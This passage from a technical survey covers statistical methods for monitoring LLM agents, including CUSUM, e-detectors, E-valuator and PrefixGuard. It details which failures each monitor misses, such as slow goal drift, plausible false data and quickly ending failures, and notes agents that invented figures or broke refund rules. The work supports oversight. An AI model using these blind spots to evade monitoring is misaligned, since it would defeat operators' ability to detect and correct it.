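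The operator still has to set the upper limit $\mu_0$ from a sample of healthy episodes. If 20 of 200 healthy episodes contained a violation, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher. A cautious operator could use the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is about 14%. Raising $\mu_0$ from 10% to 14% increases the leading term of the delay in detecting a rise to 30% from 45 episodes to about 82, even with the best choice of $\lambda$. More healthy data would narrow the interval and remove most of the added delay.

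### Why a large ARL is not enough

A high ARL does not rule out early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives a deliberately unrealistic rule that raises an alarm at step 1 with probability one half and otherwise at step 7. Its ARL is 4, yet it raises a false alarm at step 1 on half of all healthy streams. A more realistic chart, with a low limit on the first score and a higher one afterwards, has an ARL of 100 and a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first step.

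An e-detector cannot behave like this. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm within $m$ steps is at most

$$P_\infty(T \le m) \le \frac{m}{A}.$$

With $A = 100$, the chance of a false alarm on the first step is at most 1%. The proof applies the defining inequality at the alarm or at step $m$, whichever comes first. The bound requires $M$ to start at zero and every bet to be fair given the past, but the scores need not be independent. A head start of 50 breaks the first condition and weakens the bound from $m/A$ to $(m + 50)/A$.

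In exchange for its early false alarms, Ramdas's chart detects early shifts faster. If the mean has already shifted by one standard deviation at the start, the chart detects the shift on the first step 39% of the time, while no rule that obeys the bound with $A = 100$ can exceed 9.2%. Its worst-case delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 steps compared with 10.8 for a chart with a constant limit. An operator who has just repaired an agent might accept this trade-off, but should be aware of it when choosing the chart.

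Ramdas also proves a more general bound that lets the length of the monitoring period depend on the data. If $\sigma$ is the step at which monitoring ends, then $P_\infty(T \le \sigma) \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\sigma]/A$. This suits agents, because an episode ends when the agent finishes or gives up, and that step isn't known in advance. If healthy episodes average 50 steps and the detector restarts with each one, a threshold of 1,000 interrupts at most 5% of them. Conversely, any alarm rule that satisfies this bound for every such $\sigma$ is equivalent to some e-detector with threshold $A$.

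At 200 healthy episodes a day, however, 5% could mean ten false alarms a day. To guarantee no more than one per 90 days on average, the threshold must be $50 \times 18{,}000 = 900{,}000$. In the running example, that raises the leading term of the delay from 14 steps to 27.

A second paper, Ramdas (2026), *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, shows that an ARL can mean little by itself. It constructs a case in which no bet can make money grow at a steady rate after the change, yet a rule meets its ARL target to within two steps and has a worst-case delay of at most two. The $m/A$ bound makes this impossible. Under that bound, a change is detectable, with a delay that grows only with $\log A$, exactly when a countable list of tests on finite blocks of scores includes one that is more likely to give a positive result after the change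 than under any healthy distribution.

For some monitors, even one false alarm would be too many, for example if an alarm shuts down every agent a company runs. The operator can then limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues note that the same construction works if the bettor puts in at most one unit in total, so later bets must start with less money. For example, the bet that begins at step $s$ can start with $1/(s(s+1))$, because these amounts add up to 1. If the alarm is raised when the bettor's total reaches 20, a departure at step 10 in the running example takes about 15 steps to detect, and one at step 1,000 takes about 34. With an ARL of 1,000, detection takes about 14 steps no matter when the departure begins. The stricter guarantee therefore adds little delay in a short audit, but much more in a monitor that runs for months.

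### When the healthy average is unknown

Some methods, such as *conformal test martingales*, do not even need an upper limit on the healthy mean. They use bets on the rank of each new score among all the scores so far. If the tenth score is higher than eight of the previous nine, for example, its rank $p$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0.8 and 0.9. If the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, these ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the scores. The bettor wins when too many ranks are high or too many are low.

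In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. When the bets were based on the prediction errors of a small neural network, the bettor's fortune passed 100 after a median of 55 red wines. When they were based on the absolute errors of a different model, it took 720. In some tests the fortune stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines, because by then red wines counted as normal.

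The standard versions can also be very slow. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change. An agent that had behaved well for 10,000 steps could then stray for 900 steps before an alarm. Their method restarts the bets at every step and learns from the data what to bet on. This reduces the delay to a logarithmic rate, the best possible when the change comes late. The version that controls the ARL also satisfies the $m/A$ bound.

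Saha and Ramdas compute a separate total of bets against each candidate baseline and raise an alarm only when the smallest total reaches $A$. An alarm therefore requires evidence against every baseline that the stream could have followed without changing. The $m/A$ bound holds here too, but the results on delay assume a long healthy stretch before the change. If an agent's behaviour changes at its fifth step, the hypothesis that it has always behaved in the new way soon fits the scores well, which can keep the smallest total below $A$.

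### Monitoring-by-Betting

All these methods need a score, and a score chosen in advance may miss the change that actually happens. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn what to look for while it runs. It starts with a *calibration set* of $m$ healthy examples $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$, and then repeats three steps:

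1. From the stream so far, it estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier $f_t$ to tell the later observations from the earlier ones. The classifier supplies the suspected direction of change.
2. When the next observation $X_t$ arrives, it compares the classifier's output with the average output on the calibration set:
$$e_t = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(Z_i)\Big).$$
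3. It updates $M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,e_t$ and raises an alarm at the threshold $A$.

If nothing has changed, the classifier has learned only noise, and its output on the new observation should be no higher on average than on the calibration set. The classifier must not train on the calibration examples, because that would bias the comparison.

The classifier can use either embeddings or answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes after reading the stream. Zhou and colleagues tested both inputs on three sources of data. In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the ambience rose from 52% to 88%. In photographs of birds, either yellow bills or white crowns became more common. The third source was clinicians' edits to AI-drafted medical notes, before and after a model update.

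The learning monitors were generally faster than monitors with a fixed score. The question-based version was the fastest on the reviews, where it soon arrived at questions about atmosphere. A fixed monitor was slow on the reviews even though its designers had given it a description of the right change. On the medical notes, embeddings worked better than questions, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. The questions still helped with diagnosis, since they indicated that clinicians were deleting unnecessary material less often. The questions cost a median of \$13.59 in model calls per stream of notes.

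All the experiments used only 30 calibration examples. In simulations without a change, Zhou and colleagues found that the measured ARL exceeded its target in every setting except a calibration set of 10 with a target of 10,000.

That result is an average over many calibration sets, and an operator has only one. In the simulations with a fixed score, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.22, so the mean of 30 has a standard error of 0.04. In about one set in six, the mean is too low by at least that much. Each bet then makes a profit of about 2% on average even while the agent is healthy, and the bettor's money reaches 10,000 after a few hundred steps. In other sets the mean is too high, and their enormous ARLs pull the average up. Retraining the classifier should reduce the problem, because the errors of different classifiers partly cancel. With a fixed score, though, it would take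 about 320 examples before the bettor's money stopped growing when the mean was one standard error too low.

The theorem behind the method guarantees the ARL only in the limit of a large calibration set. It also assumes that the observations are independent, that the calibration examples come from the same healthy distribution, and that the classifiers are not too flexible. A question-based monitor needs the language model that answers its questions to stay the same, so a silent update by the provider could cause a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues drew the examples in their streams at random from pools, which removes the dependence between neighbouring observations that an agent's steps would have.

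### When scores depend on one another

When neighbouring scores in the running example have a correlation of 0.5, each adds only a third as much evidence as an independent score, as shown earlier. For the same reason, the variance of a long sum of healthy scores is three times what it would be if they were independent. If one treats the CUSUM total as a continuous random path, a *diffusion*, with long-run variance $v$ per step, the ARL is

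$$\frac{v}{2k^2}\left(e^{2kh/v} - 1 - \frac{2kh}{v}\right).$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, this gives about 285 steps for independent scores ($v = 1$) and about 16 for correlated ones ($v = 3$).

The figure of 285 is much lower than the 938 given earlier for the same detector because a continuous path triggers an alarm the instant it touches the threshold, while the real detector checks only once per step and misses brief crossings between steps. Siegmund's formula corrects for this. A similar correction, scaled up for the larger swings, raises the figure for correlated scores from 16 to about 42. The true value is probably higher still, because correlated scores do not reach their full long-run variance within a few steps. Even so, the ARL falls by a factor of roughly 20, and the operator would see frequent unexplained alarms.

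E-detectors allow dependence only if each bet remains fair given the past. In the example with a 10% rate of violations, a correlation of 0.5 means that a healthy agent commits a violation 55% of the time after a violation and 5% of the time after a clean episode. After a violation, the next bet with $\lambda = 2$ then multiplies the bettor's money by $0.55 \times 2.8 + 0.45 \times 0.8 = 1.9$ on average, even though the agent is healthy, so the guarantee no longer holds. Dependence also breaks the exchangeability that conformal methods rely on.

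One remedy is to monitor *prediction residuals*, the differences between each score and its forecast from the previous one. Here the residual is $x_t - 0.5\,x_{t-1}$. At the baseline these residuals are independent, so the usual thresholds apply after dividing by their standard deviation of 0.87. But the forecast soon absorbs half of any lasting shift. A departure that raises the mean by 1 raises the first residual by 1 and the later ones by only 0.5. At an ARL of 938, a CUSUM designed for that smaller shift has a delay of about 25 steps, compared with 10 for independent scores. (The limiting formula gives 41, but it is less accurate for small shifts.)

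The correlation also has to be estimated, and with 30 consecutive scores the standard error is about 0.16. Those 30 scores estimate the healthy mean only as precisely as 10 independent scores would, so it is better to collect calibration scores from many different episodes.

Residuals are the simplest case of a conditional model, which predicts the next healthy score from what is known beforehand, such as the type of task or whether the last command failed. An e-detector can use the prediction in place of $\mu_0$. In the example, the predicted violation rate would be 55% after a violation and 5% after a clean episode. Saha and Ramdas extend their method to yes-or-no streams in which each result depends on the last, and the extended method keeps its guarantee even when these two rates are unknown. The danger is that a conditional model partly discounts persistent violations, because a long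 series of them is weaker evidence of a departure if violations normally come in clusters.

An operator who cannot find a good model can set the threshold by resampling. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) describes a CUSUM for data whose distribution and correlation are unknown. The method joins randomly chosen blocks of consecutive healthy observations into artificial streams, runs the detector on them, and adjusts the threshold until the ARL reaches its target. Keeping neighbouring observations together preserves most of the dependence between them. But the resampled streams contain only the kinds of healthy behaviour in the original data, so a rare, harmless excursion missing from that data can still cause a false alarm.

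The last remedy is to give each episode a single score, since episodes depend on one another less than neighbouring steps do. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 50 healthy scores has a standard deviation of 0.24. A shift of 1 throughout the episode moves this average by about four standard deviations, so one episode is usually enough to detect it. But if the shift affects only the last ten steps, the average moves by less than one standard deviation.

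## Detecting departures within a single episode

To stop an agent before it finishes, a monitor has to detect a departure from the steps of one episode. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM for this purpose on a collection of 2,823 episodes. The agents used three small language models that ran locally and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most of the tests, Dubey introduced a fault at a known step, such as a tool that starts returning errors, and measured whether an alarm followed. (One part of the paper describes every episode as a live agent using real tools, but another counts only 770 of that kind.)

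### From step records to an alarm

At each step, the monitor records 43 numbers in three groups, or *channels*. Thirty-two numbers summarise the text of the step, four measure how confident the language model was in its wording, and seven describe the action, including how long it took and whether it caused an error. The monitor then works as follows:

1. It predicts each record from the earlier ones, using several *echo-state networks*. These are recurrent neural networks with fixed random connections, so training only has to fit a final layer, which takes 1.7 seconds. All the training episodes are healthy.
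2. In each channel, it measures the *surprise*. Let $r_k$ be the size of network $k$'s largest prediction error in the channel, after dividing each error by its usual size in healthy episodes. With $K$ networks, the surprise is the average of the squares:
$$\text{surprise} = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_K^2}{K}.$$
3. It expresses the surprise relative to its normal level and adds it up in a separate CUSUM for each channel.
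4. It takes the largest of the three totals and raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold.

Dubey sets the threshold using a separate group of healthy episodes, the validation episodes, so that only a chosen share of them would trigger an alarm. If that share is 5% and there are 100 validation episodes, five would have a peak above the threshold.

Choosing the threshold this way avoids two difficulties described earlier. First, neighbouring scores depend on one another in the validation episodes much as they will in use, so the threshold accounts for this dependence without a model of it. Second, the peaks include any excursions that healthy agents made, so the threshold is higher if agents often stray and recover, whereas an ARL ignores excursions.

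Keeping the channels separate matters because an average can hide a change in one measure, as with Rath's index. If a fault adds 4 to the squared error of each of the four confidence numbers, the average over all 43 rises by only 0.37. In *Trajectory Guard* (2026), averaging the embeddings of all the steps in an episode similarly hid the abnormal steps. In Dubey's simulations, taking the largest channel total mattered more than the choice of network. A conventional recurrent network did better than the echo-state networks when given the same CUSUM treatment, though it took 68 seconds to train.

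The surprise is a squared error with no upper limit, so one very unusual step can trigger an alarm by itself. In the examples Dubey plots, the alarm comes one step after the fault, which is too soon to see whether the agent recovers. Dubey doesn't test recovery either, since each episode is either healthy or contains a fault that leads to failure. The first coding agent, whose package server stops responding for four steps, could easily look like one of these failures.

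### Which failures the monitor detected

The next table gives detection rates for the main monitor, across up to nine datasets of real agents.

| Fault | What happens | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool cascade | Tool errors accumulate | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Goal drift | The agent abruptly turns to another goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
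| Malformed data | A tool returns garbled results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | A search returns irrelevant text | 0–20% |

The monitor did worst on the last two faults, which corrupt what the agent reads but may hardly change how it behaves. Dubey therefore added nine measures of the content of tool results, such as their similarity to the query. This raised detection of content faults from 27% to 58%, and of behavioural faults from 74% to 79%. The remaining gap is partly unavoidable, because a plausible but false number leaves no trace in the step records.

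An abstract posted online for *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports 71% detection at a 5% false-alarm budget on the 2,823 agent episodes. In the paper itself, that figure comes from step records that Dubey simulated without a language model. The table is better evidence of what the monitor would do in practice, and its ranges are too wide to support a single rate.

### How many steps remain

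CUSUM accumulates evidence over time, so its advantage should depend on how many steps remain after a fault. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a memoryless detector based on *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far the numbers recorded at one step lie from their healthy average, allowing for correlations between them. CUSUM's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when three or fewer steps followed the fault, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

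The comparison covers 1,002 episodes with faults. CUSUM caught 64% of them and the memoryless detector caught 43%. Both detectors caught 372 episodes, CUSUM alone caught 273, the memoryless detector alone caught 57, and neither caught 300. Some of these episodes may be simulated, because Dubey's analysis of how to combine the two detectors covers the same number of episodes and includes a simulator among its datasets.

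On two datasets of short episodes, a memoryless detector did better than CUSUM, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 on one and 0.67 compared with 0.56 on the other. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed episode higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The monitor detected 57% of faults with a local model but only 38% with Gemini, mostly because Gemini's episodes had fewer steps left after the fault (a median of four, compared with eight). Among episodes with similar numbers of steps left, the rates were 56% with the local model and 53% with Gemini.

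The hardest test used AFTraj-2K, a dataset from another research group, which labels the step where each failed episode went wrong. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, so it ranked failed episodes above healthy ones fairly well. But at the 5% false-alarm budget it detected only 4.8% of failures, no more than random alarms would. Of the 771 failures, 61% ended within three steps of the labelled error, and the monitor caught none of these. Only 53 failures had nine or more steps left after the error. The monitor caught about half of these, or about 27 of its 37 total detections.

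How typical such late failures are depends partly on what counts as the start of a failure. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn of a failed episode was to the failure. In two agent benchmarks, only about a tenth of turns received high ratings, and the first of these came, on average, 63% to 69% of the way through the episode. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems and concluded that faults enter early, often before the step that human labels call decisive. Both findings can be true if the consequences of an early fault take time to become obvious. A monitor whose score responds to the early fault would then have more steps in which to detect the failure than AFTraj-2K's labels suggest.

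### Other agents, natural failures and slow drift

The monitor's baseline for normal behaviour is specific to the agent it was calibrated on. When Dubey calibrated it on one local model and applied it to another with the same tasks and tools, its AUROC fell to 0.53 and it raised an alarm in 75% of healthy episodes. After recalibration on the second model, AUROC rose to 0.89. An operator would therefore need new healthy episodes after changing the model, and probably after changing the tools or settings. The echo-state networks are quick to retrain, but collecting those episodes could take much longer.

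Dubey also collected 30 episodes without introducing faults, at a higher *temperature*, which makes a language model's output more random. Eleven failed. In seven, the agent stopped without answering. In three it invented counts, and in one it combined retrieved material into an unsupported answer. With its existing calibration, the monitor caught one of the three episodes with invented counts. It generally scored failed episodes lower than healthy ones, with an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.42. One likely reason is that agents that gave up took fewer steps, giving the CUSUM total less chance to rise.

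Even after recalibration on healthy episodes at the same temperature, the monitor raised false alarms in 36% of them. A follow-up of 55 episodes produced two invented figures, fewer than the ten that Dubey had set in advance as the minimum for a conclusion. These samples are too small to estimate how well the monitor detects natural failures, but they show that good results on introduced faults may not carry over to natural ones.

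None of the monitors that measure surprise at each step detected slow goal drift, although Dubey had added CUSUM partly to catch it. The monitor detects the abrupt goal changes in the table because the first steps after them are hard to predict. During a slow change, each record resembles the last, so the predictions change along with the agent's behaviour. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 standard deviations per step and the monitor predicts that each score will equal the previous one. After 20 steps, the score is 2 standard deviations above the baseline, yet each prediction has been wrong by only 0.1 on average. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 would discard errors that small. Comparing the scores with a fixed baseline would avoid this problem, but the monitor would then have to account for tasks whose normal behaviour changes as they progress.

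### Checks and judges

Dubey compared the monitor with simple programs that check particular facts. One recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another checks whether the agent made every call the task requires. The results below are for the same episodes, at a low and a high temperature.

| | Failures caught, low | False alarms, low | Failures caught, high | False alarms, high |
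|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the total | 60% | 0 of 63 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Both checks | 96% | 0 of 63 | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 | 40% | 6 of 38 |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the low-temperature episodes, so the results on those episodes overstate how well the checks work. On 120 later episodes with new tasks, the two checks together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy episodes. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. The checks also caught all 110 failures of a different model without adjustment.

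These checks do well because the tasks have a total to recalculate and a known list of necessary calls. They also examine a finished answer, so they can prevent an agent from delivering it but cannot reduce the number of steps it took. A third check runs earlier and tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy episodes and caught 46% of cases of corrupted context, nearly always within one step. An even simpler check, for whether the last step contains an answer, caught all seven agents that gave up.

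Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 prompts from agent episodes. It detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of corrupted-context cases, while the CUSUM monitor caught every corrupted-context case in the same dataset. This is a good reason to use both, though the monitor did not catch all the content faults in the earlier table.

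One way to combine the monitor and the judge is to call the judge only when the monitor raises an alarm. Dubey first simulated this with a hypothetical judge that detected 90% of failures and had a 2% false-alarm rate. The combination caught 82% as many failures as judging every step, with 8% of the calls. When Dubey used the real judge's measured rates instead, it caught only 43% as many. It still avoided nearly all the calls, but its usefulness depends on the judge.

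### Repairing flagged episodes

When the checks flagged an answer, Dubey returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Because a retry can succeed by luck, a control group repeated the rest of the episode without extra information, which recovered 16% of 55 failed episodes. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the correct value, recovered 45%.

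Across all 120 test episodes, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%. Repetition alone would have raised it to about 60%, so roughly 16 of the 25 recoveries are due to the information about the failed check. Dubey tried four other kinds of help, including giving the agent the recalculated total, but none was clearly better than repetition after correcting for the number of comparisons. The repair broke no successful episodes, because the checks had not flagged any of them.

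That last result would probably not hold for a monitor that often interrupts healthy agents. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94 to decide when to warn an agent or undo its last action. On a question-answering benchmark, these interventions lowered one agent's success rate by at least 25 percentage points. The damage to episodes that would otherwise have succeeded outweighed the benefit of accurate predictions.

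In a separate test on 25 live episodes, Dubey tried repairs after the CUSUM monitor raised an alarm. Repetition fixed four of five cases of goal drift but no other kind of fault. If a tool is broken, for example, the agent gets the same bad result again. Agents stuck in a loop still benefited, because the episode ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

### E-valuator

Dubey's monitor learns only what healthy behaviour looks like. *E-valuator* also learns from failures, using scores from a *verifier*, which is any model that rates an agent's progress after each step. A verifier can be a judge or a smaller model trained to rate steps. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, compare two explanations of the scores $S_1, \dots, S_t$ so far: that they come from an episode that will succeed, with density $p_1$, or from one that will fail, with density $p_0$. The test statistic is

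$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)}.$$

If the two densities were known exactly, $M_t$ would be one of the e-processes described earlier. An alarm at $M_t \ge 10$ would then interrupt at most 10% of successful episodes, however many steps they had. In practice, nobody knows the densities, so E-valuator estimates their ratio with a separate classifier for each step. If $g_t$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability of success given the scores so far, and $\pi$ is the overall success rate, then

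$$M_t \approx \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose 60% of episodes succeed overall, and the scores so far reduce the estimated chance of success to 20%. The statistic is then $4 \times 1.5 = 6$. The classifier uses the whole series of scores, so the method doesn't have to assume they are independent.

Because the estimated ratio contains errors, a threshold of 10 no longer guarantees the 10% limit. E-valuator therefore records the highest value of $M_t$ in each of a second group of successful episodes, the calibration episodes, and chooses one of these peaks as the threshold. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration episodes, the detector will interrupt at most a fraction $\alpha$ of future successful episodes. This holds even if the classifiers are poor, although the detector may then catch few failures. The guarantee requires future successful episodes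 to come from the same distribution as the calibration episodes.

The number $n$ of successful episodes in the second group must be at least

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Sadhuka and colleagues assign nine-tenths of the total false-alarm limit to $\alpha$ and one-tenth to $\delta$. A limit of 10% then requires 49 successful episodes, 5% requires 116 and 1% requires 765. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and so never raises an alarm. It needs further episodes, both successful and failed, to train the classifiers. In their experiments, a few hundred in total were enough.

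E-valuator's definition of a false alarm suits excursions better than an ARL does. An agent that strays and then recovers in time to succeed counts as a success, so stopping it is a false alarm. The operator can therefore limit how often false alarms happen without describing what an excursion looks like. However, the limit applies to successful episodes as a whole, so if few of them contain an excursion, the detector could still stop most of those few.

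### What E-valuator achieved

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets of mathematical problems and questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit throughout. With a 40% limit on one question-answering dataset, it caught 78% of failures and interrupted 31% of successful episodes. Using the verifier's raw scores instead caught 84% of failures but interrupted 60% of successful episodes. Such high limits would be impractical for most operators, but the verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70.

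Stopping failures early also saves computation. On one set of mathematical problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the correct answers while using 84% of the tokens. This is only slightly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would keep about 84% of the correct answers and use about as many tokens. The best reported result is more convincing, with up to 90% of the correct answers kept using 80% of the tokens.

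On the mathematical problems, many alarms came right after the first action. Such an alarm may mean that the task looks too hard for the agent, but it is not evidence that the agent's behaviour has changed. E-valuator predicts whether an episode will fail, which overlaps with detecting a departure but is not the same thing. Unlike CUSUM, it does not estimate when a change began.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) independently compared E-valuator with a much simpler rule, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed limit calibrated on labelled episodes. On mathematical problems, the cautious version of this rule caught about as many failures as E-valuator with its calibrated threshold, and caught them earlier. E-valuator with its theoretical threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit in one setting, as expected when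 the density ratio is only an estimate.

Sadhuka and colleagues had tested a similar fixed limit and found it much weaker, catching only 36% of failures on the question-answering dataset. The quality of the verifier probably explains much of the disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues used a newer verifier for mathematics, and several monitors using it caught over 90% of a weak model's failures at a false-alarm limit of 30%. When they replaced the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, the detection rate fell to around 50%. Their measure of speed also covers only the failures that a method detects, so a method that catches harder cases as well can appear slower.

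### Monitors trained on failures

With enough labelled failures, an operator can train a model to give warnings directly. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) label each episode only by its final outcome. Their monitor converts each action and its result into word frequencies, and a small recurrent network updates the estimated risk of failure after every step. The operator chooses how far ahead to predict, for example whether the episode will fail within the next three steps. The monitor makes no language-model calls while running.

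On four agent benchmarks, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failures on average, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate. Two of the older methods that Huang and colleagues tested caught as many failures on some benchmarks, but usually just before the episode ended. Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures, because the label then marks many steps as risky before anything has visibly gone wrong. The tests used the same benchmarks and agents as the training data, so it is unknown how well PrefixGuard works on new ones. This needs testing before deployment, because Dubey's monitor transferred badly between models.

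Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who created the AFTraj-2K dataset, trained AgentForesight, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to read the episode after each step and decide whether to continue. Its training labels marked the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which a correction could still have led to success. On held-out episodes, it identified the exact step in about 60% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.4% of healthy episodes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, identified the exact step in 54% of failures but raised false alarms in 43% of healthy episodes. AgentForesight is much more accurate on AFTraj-2K than Dubey's CUSUM monitor, but it needs step-level labels and a language-model call at every step.

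The 2.4% rate does not measure how often AgentForesight would stop an agent that was about to recover. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues removed successful episodes from the dataset if they contained an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its purpose. They also discarded attempts to induce a failure when the agent recovered. This filtering makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the excursions that are hardest to distinguish from departures.

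The methods differ in what an operator must supply and in the failures they are likely to miss.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dubey's CUSUM monitor | Healthy episodes from the same agent and settings | Slow drift, plausible false data and most failures that end quickly |
| Deterministic checks | A fact or rule to verify | Anything the checks do not cover |
| Judge at every step | A language-model call per step | Failures it misreads, such as most corrupted context in Dubey's test |
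| E-valuator | A verifier and outcome labels | Failures that the verifier scores like successes |
| PrefixGuard | Outcome labels for many episodes | Unknown for new tasks and agents |
| AgentForesight | Step labels and a language-model call per step | About four in ten exact error steps |

A successful outcome can hide harmful behaviour. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful customer-service episodes against five rules, such as sending refunds only to an approved payment method, and found violations in 21. A monitor trained on those outcomes would not learn to raise an alarm when an agent breaks the same rules again.

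## Monitoring across episodes when the baseline or the judge changes

When an operator monitors agents for weeks or months, the scores may change even though no agent has departed from its task. Agents with a memory learn from their surroundings, so their healthy behaviour may differ between March and June. The judge that scores them may also change and give the same behaviour different scores.

### Scoring a group of agents with fixed questions

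Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, monitor groups of agents that learn from one another. Every agent answers the same questions at each time point, so a change in the mix of tasks cannot affect the result. The method turns the answers into one number per time point:

1. Each agent answers each of $M$ questions, if necessary several times. Averaging the embeddings of the repeated answers gives a matrix $\bar{X}_n^{(t)}$ for agent $n$ at time $t$, with one row per question.
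2. The difference between any two of these matrices is
$$D = \frac{1}{M}\,\big\|\bar{X}_n^{(t)} - \bar{X}_{n'}^{(t')}\big\|_F,$$
where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It compares two agents, or one agent at two times.
3. A technique called *multidimensional scaling* represents each agent at each time as a point, so that the distances between points match these differences as closely as possible.
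4. The method then measures how far the whole group's points at one time lie from its points at another, and applies scaling again. This gives a single coordinate $\phi^{(t)}$ for each time.

The first three steps come from *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025), which uses them to test whether an agent changed between two dates. The test repeatedly shuffles the agent's answers between the dates and checks whether the real distance is unusually large compared with the distances after shuffling. This works for a single comparison, such as before and after an update. But if agents are always learning, the test will tend to find a change between any two dates that are far enough apart.

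The published chart cannot be used for live monitoring because Helm and colleagues fit the coordinates to all time points together, so the value of $\phi^{(t)}$ depends partly on answers given after time $t$. A live version would have to fix the coordinates using an early reference period. The value also describes the whole group of agents, so an alarm does not show which agent changed.

### Fixed and moving baselines

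Helm and colleagues apply a Shewhart chart to $\phi^{(t)}$. It raises an alarm when the number falls outside

$$\hat{\mu} \pm k\,\hat{\sigma},$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation over a *reference window* of earlier time points. A fixed window always covers the same early period. A moving window covers the latest $w$ time points, so the limits follow the scores.

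They compared the two in a simulation with five agents, all using the language model GPT-4o mini. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, such as "What is the weather today?" Each agent began with the answers to a fifth of the questions and received updates only for those. It could learn the rest only by asking the other agents, five questions at a time.

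The agents had to change some of their answers to do well. Those that kept the first answer they learned fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. Agents that gave more weight to recent memories stayed much more accurate, but their answers never settled.

Helm and colleagues ran both charts on a group of these adapting agents. The fixed chart's limits came from time points 100 to 300. After that, the monitored number repeatedly fell below the lower limit, although the agents were only adapting to changes in the world. The moving chart, with a window of 200 time points, stayed mostly within its limits. The plot covers only one simulated group, but the fixed chart would fail in the same way wherever the right answers keep moving further from the old ones.

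Disease surveillance has long used moving baselines for a similar reason, since ordinary illness rises and falls with the seasons. *FluBreaks* describes EARS, a family of detectors that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed, and notes that a short baseline shields a detector from seasonal change. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas. The EARS detector C1 compares the current count with the previous seven. C2 also uses seven counts but skips the two just before the current one, which keeps current data out of the baseline, as *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* explains.

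The gap matters even though it is short. Suppose an outbreak raises counts by four standard deviations and keeps them there. By the third outbreak count, C1's window contains two outbreak counts, which raise both the mean and the standard deviation. The current count is then only about 1.3 estimated standard deviations above the mean, well below the alarm limit of 3. C2's window still contains only healthy counts, so the current count is about 4 standard deviations above the mean. After a few more counts, C2 has the same problem as C1.

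A short window also gives a poor estimate of the baseline. With seven independent, normally distributed counts and a limit of 3, the false-alarm probability is about 1.5% per count, compared with 0.13% if the baseline were known exactly. A window of 200, like the one in the agent simulation, removes nearly all of the excess false alarms but takes longer to adapt to legitimate changes.

### What a moving baseline can miss

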